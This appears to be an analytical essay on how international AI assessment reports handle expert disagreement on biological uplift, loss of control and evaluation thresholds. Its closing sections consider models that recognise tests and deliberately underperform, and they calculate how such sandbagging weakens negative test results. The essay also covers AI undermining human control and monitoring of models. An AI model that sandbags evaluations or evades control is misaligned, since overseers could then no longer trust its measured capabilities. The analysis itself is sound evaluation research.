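The choice of doubling time makes a large difference over a few years. Suppose AI could handle half-hour tasks at the end of 2025. If that length doubles every seven months, it will reach about 58 hours by the end of 2029, or roughly seven working days. If it doubles every four months, it will reach 2,048 hours, or about a working year. This helps explain why the two reports' forecasts differ so much. If the trend continues, Bengio and colleagues, who use the seven-month rate, expect AI to handle tasks of several days by 2030, while the UN panel expects AI agents to complete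 tasks of days or weeks "soon".

So the two claims do not conflict, because one is a length and the other a rate of growth. They are not independent evidence, since both depend on METR's tasks and its estimates of how long people take. Adding "at an 80% success rate" to the first summary and the dates of the two trends to the second would have fixed both.

### Whether AI helps novices make biological weapons

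The two reports make different kinds of claims about biological misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. The UN panel describes the state of knowledge and lists the extent of the risk as poorly understood.

The first claim rests on decisions by three companies. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and a version of GPT-5 as having "High" capability under its own framework, and called this a precaution because it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that further tests would show the model had reached the relevant threshold, though its tests so far had not. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk. Each developer tested its own models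 against its own thresholds. The writers mark such company sources with an asterisk, so readers can at least see where the information comes from.

Whether a company can rule out a danger depends on its tests as well as its model. A company that ran only a small, weak test could truthfully say it "could not rule out" danger from almost any model. Even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could not rule out that AI doubled novices' chances. The phrase "could not rule out" is a reasonable basis for precaution, but it doesn't show how large the danger is.

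The section on biological and chemical risks describes the evidence on real-world uplift as "mixed". Models do very well on written virology tests, but studies with human users have had conflicting results. A recent study by Anthropic found that its models, without safeguards, gave substantial help with tasks that stand in for steps towards a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they used older models and small, possibly unrepresentative groups. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which would have been the largest piece of evidence on the sceptical side, came out too late to include, so the balance of evidence shifted at almost the same time as the report appeared.

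The writers also explain why there is so little evidence. A realistic study of weapons development could break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and publishing it could help an attacker. Researchers therefore study harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments classify much of the remaining data. An assessment body could not remove these obstacles by improving its own procedures.

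The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI deals with the subject mainly in a single entry in its list of evidence gaps. There it states that AI is lowering the expertise needed for bioengineered agents, but cites none of the studies behind this claim. The Panel is more confident than Bengio and colleagues, who had examined the evidence in detail a few months earlier and found it mixed. The Panel then admits how little anyone knows, so ministers could quote the entry to support either concern or reassurance.

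The entry is also narrower than it appears. The panel's mandate excludes military uses, so the entry considers only non-state actors and leaves out any help AI might give to a government's weapons programme.

The two reports' main claims are still compatible, because a company can fail to exclude a danger whose size nobody knows.

### What the writers did when experts disagreed

Where a number was disputed, the Safety Report gives a range. It cites research finding that better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. Over four years, a factor of two a year compounds to 16, and a factor of six to about 1,300. Bengio and colleagues seem to have made a mistake when they write that progress at the upper end could mean 10 to 100 times less computing power for the same capabilities by 2030, because yearly factors of two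 to three would give that result. Readers can detect this apparent mistake only because the report includes the yearly range.

A range would have meant little for loss of control, so the writers described both camps. Some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others reply that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The writers then break the dispute into three parts: whether AI will become capable of undermining human control, whether it will tend to do so, and whether people will deploy it where it can. This is the most useful treatment of a disagreement in either report, because two experts who differ about the overall danger might find that they agree about capabilities and differ only about deployment, which is much easier to study. However, the writers don't estimate how many experts are in each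 camp, so readers can't tell whether the split is nearly even or one camp is a small minority.

They were similarly even-handed about jobs. Some economists expect new work to make up for the jobs that AI replaces, while others expect lower wages and employment if AI outperforms people at nearly every task. Here too the writers named a cause of the dispute, which is disagreement over whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people can.

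They also could not determine whether AI's gains in mathematics and programming will carry over to subjects such as law, or whether current biological tests overstate or understate the risk. They note a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or enables complete novices. The answer matters to governments, which would need quite different safeguards against a few trained scientists than against thousands of amateurs.

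In some places the reports simply claimed agreement. A table in the section on current capabilities lists five things that "most experts agree" AI can do and five that it cannot, such as carrying out multi-day projects independently. The claim may well have been right, but the table cites no survey or other source, so readers cannot check what "most" means.

The writers were most confident about the failings of the tests, stating without qualification that current evaluation methods give unreliable assessments of what AI models can do and how they tend to behave. One of their examples is a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

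That confidence gives governments less guidance than it might, because the tests can err in either direction. Ordinary benchmarks tend to exaggerate how useful a system will be at real work, while a model that deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous capabilities would seem safer than it is. Experts can therefore agree that the tests are poor and still disagree about whether AI is more or less dangerous than it looks.

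The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus, and on economics it does so well. It reports estimates that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, and others that AI will raise economic output by 5% to 7%. It also cites a study that found a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI, and Danish data that showed almost no effect. It suggests that different national institutions may explain the gap.

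The panel is less open about disputes over the future of AI. Bengio and colleagues offer four scenarios, but the UN panel describes one path, from today's reasoning models to networks of agents and "ultimately, self-improving systems". In its discussion of AI agents, the panel writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, and it does not mention there that some experts consider such scenarios implausible. Its list of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions includes biological misuse but not loss of control. A government that read only the UN report could easily conclude that scientists agree about loss of control, although the Safety Report, under the same Chair, describes them as deeply divided.

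## The case for publishing the disagreement

Advocates of publishing disagreement argue that decision-makers most need to know how much informed people disagree, and why. An agreed text tends to leave out both, because contributors negotiate until they reach wording everyone can accept.

Suppose that half of a 40-member panel puts the chance of some AI catastrophe at 1% and the other half puts it at 40%. The average is 20.5%, which no member believes. A different pooling rule would give a different figure, but any figure well inside the gap would still be one that no member believes.

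The average also leaves out the disagreement, which a government could use to decide whether to pay for more research. Suppose that the catastrophe would cost $100 billion and that a $5 billion safeguard would halve its probability. At 20.5%, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of $10.25 billion, so it seems clearly worth buying. At 40% it prevents $20 billion, but at 1% it prevents only $0.5 billion, for a net loss of $4.5 billion. A minister who considers the two halves equally likely to be right should still buy it if the decision can't wait. But a study that showed which half was right would be worth up to $2.25 billion, because it would have a 50% chance of sparing the government that net loss. If all 40 members had believed 20.5%, the average would be the same, but there would be no such dispute for a study to settle.

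Real estimates are even further apart. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the AI researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

### What the IPCC left out of its sea-level range

The best-known evidence that consensus can understate a danger comes from the IPCC's 2007 report, which projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the last decade of this century. The range left out any rapid future change in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Satellites had recently shown some glaciers speeding up, but the models of the time could not reproduce this, and the IPCC found no basis in the published research for an agreed figure.

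Scientists disagreed about how much the faster ice would add, and the range they published included nothing for it. The IPCC disclosed the omission and declined to give an upper bound, but a hurried reader would still have remembered 0.59 metres. The IPCC's 2001 report had given a top figure of 0.88 metres, so that reader might have concluded that the outlook had improved.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) used this case in *The Limits of Consensus*. They accepted that consensus had been valuable while governments still doubted that people were warming the planet. But they argued that once governments were convinced, it became just as important to understand the extreme possibilities that a consensus may exclude or play down. An agreed range draws attention to the expected outcome, and policymakers then treat its numbers as the limits of what could happen. They wanted the IPCC to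 give more weight to evidence from outside the models and to report where its authors disagreed.

Later IPCC reports support them on sea level. The 2013 report included an estimate for faster ice flow and gave a likely rise of 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100 if emissions stayed very high. The 2021 report gave a similar range but added that, with very high emissions, a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out. The IPCC had low confidence in that figure but still published it, separately from the likely range. The reports used somewhat different scenarios and baselines, so their figures are not strictly comparable.

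In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) reviewed several predictions, including those for sea-level rise and the loss of Arctic sea ice, and concluded that climate scientists had tended to underestimate change. They argue that this is because scientists value restraint and scepticism, and worry more about seeming alarmist than too calm.

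The evidence for this general tendency is weaker than the evidence on sea level. Oppenheimer is an author of both papers, so they are not independent. A review of selected predictions also can't show how often scientists err in each direction. Scientists have also exaggerated the danger, as the IPCC did in its false claim about Himalayan glaciers. The IPCC acknowledged in its 2013 report that 111 of 114 model runs had overestimated how fast the planet's surface warmed between 1998 and 2012. That was a short period, and natural variation explains part of the gap.

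The sea-level case shows that a body can leave out the extremes of a range when it publishes only what its members agree on, but it doesn't show which extreme will be left out. An AI panel whose members mostly worry about catastrophe could leave out the view that the danger is close to zero just as easily as a cautious panel could leave out the view that it is very large.

### The charge of smoothing against the UN panel

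A week after the UN panel published its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden criticised it in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They point out that the panel has a mandate to document disagreement as well as consensus, yet presents "a smoothed broad consensus". They consider disagreement normal among forty experts from different disciplines and regions, and think that making it visible is a large part of such a panel's purpose.

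They want the panel to state how much support a finding needs to count as consensus and how it treats minority positions. Where members disagree, they want it to describe the competing views and the basis for each, with fixed terms for confidence. They also ask it to publish meeting summaries and its responses to outside experts.

Tucker and colleagues' criticism is unfair in one detail. They quote the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as noting that "no member endorses every point", which would mean that every member had rejected something. The panel actually wrote that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". That wording allows for disagreement but doesn't show that there was any, which makes it harder to prove that the panel played down disagreements.

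The best defence of the panel is that it did publish several disagreements and that the first report had a more basic job. On the economy, for example, it reports forecasts that differ by a factor of ten, and a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. On elections, it describes how Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election over digital interference, and says the role of platform amplification is still disputed. It also notes that some experts see a pattern of AI-enabled interference in recent cases, while others contest this.

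The more basic job was to give every government the same starting point. Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, reports that the panel's co-chairs described their text as a common baseline of evidence for governments everywhere, not just in the few countries that develop AI. The panel says that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. An official in one of them may need to learn what an AI agent is before a dispute between schools of thought is of much use. The panel also had only four months, and describing a dispute fairly takes longer than leaving it out.

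This is a reasonable defence of the report as a whole, but it doesn't cover the passages on loss of control, which leave out how deeply experts are divided. The panel described how economists disagree, and a government that needs a baseline also needs to know how experts disagree about loss of control.

A private ballot would have been an easy remedy. The panel could have picked its 20 most important findings and asked each member to mark "agree", "disagree" or "outside my expertise", which would have given it 800 answers to count. It could then have printed a line such as "29 of the 34 members who answered agree" beside each finding, without negotiating the wording.

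### Ways to locate a disagreement

A minority statement explains why members disagree, which a count of dissenters can't show. Members who reject a finding write a short dissent, and the body prints it beside the finding, much as many courts publish dissenting judges' opinions. The court's ruling still stands, and lawyers can see which step of the argument the minority rejected. Minority statements work best when dissenters have to cite evidence and say which part of the finding they accept. Otherwise they may only restate a general attitude to AI.

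When opinion is more evenly divided, a body can give a separate estimate for each school of thought. Forecasting studies often report results by profession, such as specialists and superforecasters, but people in one profession may hold opposite views for opposite reasons. Grouping people by the assumption they share is more informative.

Breaking the question into steps can reveal that assumption. Suppose the two halves of the imaginary panel give these estimates for the Safety Report's three parts of loss of control, with each estimate assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

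| Step | Worried half | Relaxed half |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes able to undermine human control | 80% | 70% |
| It tends to do so | 60% | 2% |
| People deploy it where it can | 85% | 70% |
| All three | 41% | 1% |

The two halves nearly agree about capability and deployment. Almost all of their 40-fold difference comes from the second row, where they differ by a factor of 30. A government that saw this table would learn that another capability benchmark would help little, but research on what AI systems tend to do when nobody is watching might help a great deal.

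Jackson and colleagues note that work on catastrophic AI risk usually leaves disagreement implicit, in a narrative or a set of scenarios. One alternative they discuss is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events with a probability attached to each link. Two groups of experts who disagree could use the same diagram with their own probabilities, and everyone could then see how new evidence about one link changed each group's overall estimate. But some experts would reject the diagram itself, for instance because they think AI could cause a catastrophe by a route it leaves out.

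Sorting people into two camps can also misrepresent their views. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) states this objection in its title. Tucker and colleagues, for example, ask why the UN panel gives so much more prominence to catastrophic risk than to the inequalities and widespread harms that existing systems cause. A table of probabilities of catastrophe would omit that complaint.

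Some of these disputes are also about values. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity reflects political assumptions, and that a promise of balance does not remove them. *Why They Disagree* (2025), by contrast, finds that disputes about AI risk are mainly about cause and prediction rather than morality. It relies on what prominent optimists and pessimists said about existential risk, jobs and human relationships on a popular podcast, whose guests are not a fair sample of experts. Both conclusions can be right, because people may disagree about facts when they discuss whether AI will escape control, and about values when they discuss whether that question deserves more attention than inequality.

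### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to test their competing claims and agree in advance on which results would change their minds. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea as an alternative to trading hostile articles, in which each side tests its rival's theory in the way most likely to make it look wrong.

The method can work very well. Kahneman had found that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it kept rising. They reanalysed Killingsworth's data with Barbara Mellers as a neutral partner and published *Income and emotional well-being* in 2023. They found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth of people and kept rising for the rest, so each had been partly right. However, they had the large advantage that the data already existed.

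The Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of the method on AI, where the event that would settle the dispute has not happened. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median probability was 20% among the concerned group, all specialists in relevant fields, and 0.12% among the sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters.

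The participants read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. A useful crux had to be resolved by 2030, so that they would not have to wait until 2100 for the answer. For each candidate question, participants estimated how likely each answer was and how they would then rate the risk of catastrophe.

These estimates have to fit together. If C is the catastrophe and Q is a "yes" to the crux, then:

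P(C) = P(Q) × P(C given Q) + P(not Q) × P(C given not Q)

One of the leading cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A concerned participant might give this a 60% chance, and put the risk of catastrophe at 30% if it happened and 5% if it didn't, which averages to a current estimate of 20%. A sceptic might give it a 10% chance, and put the risk at 0.75% if it happened and 0.05% if it didn't, which averages to 0.12%. If evaluators don't find this by the deadline, the gap between the two shrinks from about 20 percentage points to 5. If they do, it grows to 29 points, because the concerned participant's estimate rises by 10 points and the sceptic's by less than 1.

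The same arithmetic explains why good cruxes are rare. A crux can be expected to bring two participants closer together only if they disagree about how likely the finding is. If they gave it the same chance, the gap between them would on average stay the same, however much the possible answers would change their views.

In the real exercise, neither group moved substantially towards the other. Resolving one of the best short-term cruxes would close the gap by an expected 5%, or about one percentage point out of 20. *Why They Disagree* reports a similar result from earlier adversarial collaboration on AI risk, where months of structured discussion among small groups produced little convergence.

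Rosenberg and colleagues found little evidence that the sceptics and the concerned group disagreed because they had failed to engage with each other's arguments or because they expected different things in the next few years. They differed more about the longer term and about who bears the burden of proof. Many sceptics saw human extinction as an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and thought history gives good reason to expect people to adapt. Many in the concerned group thought that building something more capable than humans is dangerous unless someone shows otherwise. Events before 2030 are unlikely to settle which starting assumption is right.

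The two groups agreed much more closely on a broader question. Asked whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, by causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. The concerned group's median was about 1.3 times the sceptics', compared with about 170 times on the narrower question. The broader question covers a longer period and more kinds of harm, and it's hard to say which change mattered more. A government told only the 20% and 0.12% figures would wrongly conclude that the sceptics consider AI safe.

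The exercise didn't produce agreement, but it did help diagnose the disagreement. It gave evidence against the hopeful theory that the two sides just haven't listened to each other. It included only 22 people, whom the researchers had chosen because they disagreed, so it is weak evidence of how common each view is. An assessment body probably couldn't spend months on every disputed finding, but it might do so for one or two.

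### Agreeing on a narrower question

People who can't agree on the size of a risk may still agree on what to do next. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same course of action for different reasons. *Bridging the gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes such agreements between researchers who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about its distant ones.

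The Singapore Consensus is the clearest attempt at this in AI safety. Researchers met in Singapore in April 2025 and May 2026 to agree on what scientists should study, and left policy out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, all of whom took part as individuals. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and government safety institutes.

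The writers based a draft on the International AI Safety Report and other lists of research priorities, sent it to all participants, and revised it over several rounds to keep points of broad agreement. In 2025 they sorted the research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. In 2026 they added a fourth, making society more resilient, because incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

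Much of their agreement concerns measurement. They want more studies of uplift, with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, as well as tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and secure access for independent evaluators. Competitors can support this work because it gives none of them much of an advantage. The writers compare it to Boeing and Airbus sharing information about aviation safety.

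People can reasonably reach this kind of agreement even when their estimates of the danger differ widely. Both halves of the imaginary panel, one at 1% and the other at 40%, have reason to fund a study that could show who is right. Someone who was completely certain would not have that incentive, which may be one reason to expect fewer people like that at a meeting on safety research.

The contributors did not agree on a probability for any catastrophe. They warn that a major biological attack with AI's help "may be possible within months or years". Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 40% could sign that statement equally easily. They also describe priorities in seven policy areas, from child safety to loss of control, without saying how to divide money among them. A ministry with $100 million for research can't tell from the list whether loss of control should get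 $5 million or $50 million. It would need a view on the size of each risk, which the contributors set aside.

The Singapore Consensus does not give much independent support to the other international reports either. Bengio sits on its steering committee, and its contributors include Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the Safety Report, and Leslie Teo, a member of the UN panel.

### Choosing a convenient expert

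The most serious objection to publishing dissent is that interested parties will pick the expert they like. *Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010) describes how tobacco companies did this for decades, promoting scientists who questioned the link between smoking and disease because doubt was enough to delay regulation. Tolba worried that governments would do the same during the ozone negotiations. An AI company that opposed a safety rule could quote a minority statement from an official UN report, which would carry more authority than a paid consultant's opinion.

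However, interested parties can already pick the expert who suits them. Newspapers quote famous researchers who say that the risk is 99%, or zero, but usually don't say how many other experts agree. If an assessment body reports that 3 of its 40 members hold a view, and publishes their reasons along with the reply from the other 37, quoting one of the 3 becomes less useful to an interested party. Tobacco companies benefited from making a small minority look like half the profession, and a published count would have made that harder.

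The count offers no such protection when the experts are evenly split, because a government could then pick either side and truthfully claim scientific support. But the alternative is an agreed sentence that hides the split, and if a journalist or a departing member later revealed the disagreement, the body's other findings would lose credibility too.

Publishing vote counts would also give governments more reason to fight over appointments to the UN panel. At present a government gains little from getting a sympathetic scientist appointed, because one member in 40 can rarely change a joint text. If the panel published its votes, replacing two members of a 22 to 18 majority with sympathetic ones could produce a tie. Members might also hesitate to vote against their own government's position. A secret ballot, with signed reasons only from members who volunteer them, would reduce the pressure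 on members but not the fight over appointments.

The risk of misuse also varies from claim to claim. A body that publishes every dissent gives lobbyists material even where the evidence is strong, as it is for the claim that AI systems have improved at coding. The body could instead publish a dissent only if it has some minimum support, say four members out of 40, or presents new evidence that the majority has not answered. That rule would exclude a lone eccentric, but it might also exclude the one member who is right, so the body has to seriously consider new evidence even when only one member presents it.

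## The case for grading evidence and setting thresholds

Experts who can't agree on the size of a danger may still agree that it exists, or that nobody has ruled it out. Advocates of grading think either conclusion can be enough for a government to act on, as long as the government has decided in advance what it will do at each grade.

Suppose ten toxicologists agree that a solvent causes liver cancer in factory workers, but their estimates range from 5 to 5,000 cases a year. They won't agree on how much good a ban would do. They can still sign a statement that the solvent causes cancer, and an existing law might require gloves and ventilation wherever workers handle a carcinogenic solvent. The dispute over the number of cases then matters only if someone proposes a stricter measure, such as a ban.

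The approach can also work when nobody has proved harm. A company that wants to sell a new medicine has to show regulators that the medicine is acceptably safe. Regulators can reject it without estimating how many patients it would have hurt, because they only need to agree that the company hasn't shown it is safe enough.

### Cancer classes and the strength of evidence

The best-known grading scheme belongs to the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency. Its working groups of outside scientists judge the evidence from human studies, animal experiments and research on how an agent might cause cancer, then combine these judgements according to set rules.

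| Class | Meaning | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in humans |
| Group 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals |
| Group 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Limited evidence in humans or sufficient evidence in animals, but not both |
| Group 3 | Not classifiable | Too little evidence in either |

"Sufficient" human evidence means the group is reasonably confident that chance, bias and other causes do not explain the link. "Limited" means a causal link is credible but the group can't exclude those explanations. IARC's "probably" has no number attached, unlike the IPCC's "likely".

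IARC's classes also leave out potency, which is how much cancer a given dose causes. IARC identifies hazards, meaning things that can cause cancer in some circumstances. The risk, or how much cancer to expect, also depends on potency and people's exposure.

That is why tobacco and processed meat are both in Group 1. IARC classified processed meat in October 2015, when it estimated that each 50 grams eaten daily raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%. Someone with a 5% lifetime risk would then have a 5.9% risk. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 15 to 30, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In explaining the decision, the World Health Organization cited estimates of 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat and about a million from tobacco.

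Scientists who thought the 18% was much too high or too low could still have accepted Group 1.

### The glyphosate dispute

Grading does not always produce agreement. In March 2015, an IARC working group of 17 experts classified glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup and many other weedkillers, as "probably carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2A). That November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the EU, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans.

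EFSA, like IARC, reached a conclusion about the hazard, so the common explanation that IARC assessed the hazard and EFSA the risk only partly accounts for their disagreement. The distinction better fits a third verdict, from May 2016, when a joint panel of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization found that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer through people's diets. IARC could accept that finding without changing its classification, because a substance that causes cancer at high exposures may cause none at the levels found in food.

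IARC and EFSA did assess different things. EFSA examined glyphosate alone, because the EU approves active ingredients and leaves member states to authorise the finished products. IARC also counted studies of commercial weedkillers, which contain other chemicals. The human evidence came mostly from farmers who had used these products. EFSA accepted that some of them might damage DNA even though, in its view, pure glyphosate did not.

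They also counted different studies. IARC uses only publicly available evidence, so that outsiders can check it, while EFSA also used unpublished reports that manufacturers had submitted. Both policies have drawbacks. IARC could not use the updated results of a large study of American pesticide users, which were not published until 2018. They showed no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer that had most concerned IARC's working group. EFSA relied on studies that its critics could not read in full, and in 2019 the EU's General Court overturned its refusal to release parts of them.

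Even the same data could support both conclusions. In one experiment, researchers gave three groups of 50 male mice different doses of glyphosate and gave a fourth group none. Four mice developed a cancer of the blood vessels, all in the group with the highest dose.

IARC looked for a trend across all four groups. If the four tumours were spread at random among the 200 mice, the chance of all four being in the highest-dose group would be 0.36%. EFSA gave more weight to comparing each dosed group with the undosed one. If the four tumours were spread at random among only the 100 mice in the highest-dose and undosed groups, that chance would be 5.9%, just above the conventional 5% cutoff.

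EFSA also argued that such increases appeared only at very high doses and not consistently across experiments. That concern is reasonable, because checking many types of tumour in many experiments will turn up some striking patterns by chance. Christopher Portier, who had advised IARC's working group, and more than 90 other scientists replied in an open letter that EFSA had wrongly dismissed real trends.

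So each body could follow its own rules correctly and still contradict the other. Two AI panels could easily contradict each other in the same way if one graded a bare model using developers' confidential tests and the other graded the finished product, with its safeguards, using published research.

### Developers' levels

AI developers also set thresholds that specify in advance what action each level requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

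| | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical | High: helps people with basic technical training enough for them to create a known threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Anthropic, biological and chemical | CB-1: meaningfully helps someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | CB-2: can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon |
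| OpenAI, cybersecurity | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |

Anthropic reports its cybersecurity tests separately. The summaries of its September 2026 system cards (the documents it publishes about new models) give no numbered level for cybersecurity.

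OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High threshold, and also during development for one that reaches Critical. It measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, the measured uplift doesn't depend on how much people's other tools have improved since then. But a model could therefore count as High while adding little to what people can already do with rival models.

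Unlike IARC's classes, which rise with the strength of the evidence, the developers' levels rise with the model's abilities. A developer therefore still has to decide how much evidence it needs before assigning a level.

The developers make that decision themselves. OpenAI sets scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a level, and can follow the tests with slower studies by experts. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's leaders, then makes what the company calls a "holistic judgment". It may ask for outside opinions but doesn't have to. Senior management can accept or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

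### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached Critical in cybersecurity.

That wording shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Normally, someone who wants to restrict a product has to show that it is dangerous, so uncertainty favours the seller. If restrictions apply unless the developer can rule out a danger, the developer has to find evidence of safety to avoid them.

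It also makes agreement easier. Suppose OpenAI's experts had put the chance that Astra was Critical anywhere from 10% to 90%. They would have disagreed about whether Astra had reached that level, but all of them could have agreed that they couldn't rule it out.

OpenAI acted before reaching a firm conclusion. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and monitored every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the largest planned run, partly in response to the Hugging Face incident. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

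The framework's rule for Critical was stricter on paper. It required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, but smaller-scale training continued in August. OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, so the training may not have broken the rule. Still, it shows how much depends on whether "cannot rule out" triggers the full response or a milder one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already criticized the company for committing to little and not working out its response to Critical.

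On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

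A working attack on an unknown flaw is hard to dismiss, because the model can't have memorised it. But OpenAI's definition refers to "many" critical systems and its statement describes only a few successful attacks, so the company still had to judge that Astra could repeat them elsewhere.

Anthropic had the harder task of arguing that a model lacked an ability. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as CB-1 but not CB-2, partly because the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

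The conclusion about Opus 5.5 therefore depends partly on the earlier one about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reached "with some uncertainty", according to its *System Card* (2026) for that model. If testers missed an ability in Mythos 5.1, they could easily have missed it again in Opus 5.5. Anthropic had been unsure since at least June, when it called its decision that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. *Claude Fable 5*, a partial copy of the June system card, also reports Anthropic's view that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

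In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the model was probably below CB-2 but considered the evidence thin. Anthropic had relied heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test of RNA sequence design, the reviewers estimated that the human participants had 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model. They were also concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check of its conclusion.

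A strict "cannot rule out" rule might have put Mythos 5.1 at CB-2, because Anthropic admitted some doubt. A developer that uses the phrase needs to say how much doubt it will accept.

### What a negative test is worth

Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability. They have a test that finds the capability 70% of the time when it is present and never gives a false alarm. They run the test on the model, and it finds nothing.

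Of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the capability. The test would find it in 140 and miss it in 60. The other 800 would pass because they don't have it. So 860 models would pass, and 60 of them, or about 7%, would be dangerous. In general, if p is the prior chance and d is the detection rate:

P(capability given a negative test) = p(1 − d) ÷ (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Now suppose models sometimes recognise the test and deliberately do badly, so that the detection rate falls to 40%. The test would miss 120 of the 200 dangerous models, so 120 of the 920 models that pass would be dangerous. That is about 13%, almost twice the earlier figure, even though a pass looks the same in both cases.

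Further tests help if their mistakes are independent.

| Negative tests | Detection rate 70% | Detection rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Two | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| Three | 0.7% | 5.1% |

If a government defined "ruled out" as a chance below 1%, it would need three negative results at the higher detection rate and seven at the lower one. Deliberate underperformance also makes the tests less likely to be independent, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones, and in the worst case the second and third tests would add no information.

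Experts can also disagree about the starting figure. Someone who began at 60% would still be at 31% after one negative result from a test that finds the capability 70% of the time when it is present. An assessment body could avoid that dispute by reporting the test's detection rate, which each government could apply to its own starting figure. Evaluators could estimate this rate by training a capable model to hide its ability and counting how often the test still finds it. However, a model that hid its ability without such training might behave differently.

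In its framework, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, the company plans either to use methods that overcome this or to assume a cautious upper bound on its true score. Both approaches are sensible, but choosing the upper bound also requires judgement.

### Labels that sound like sizes

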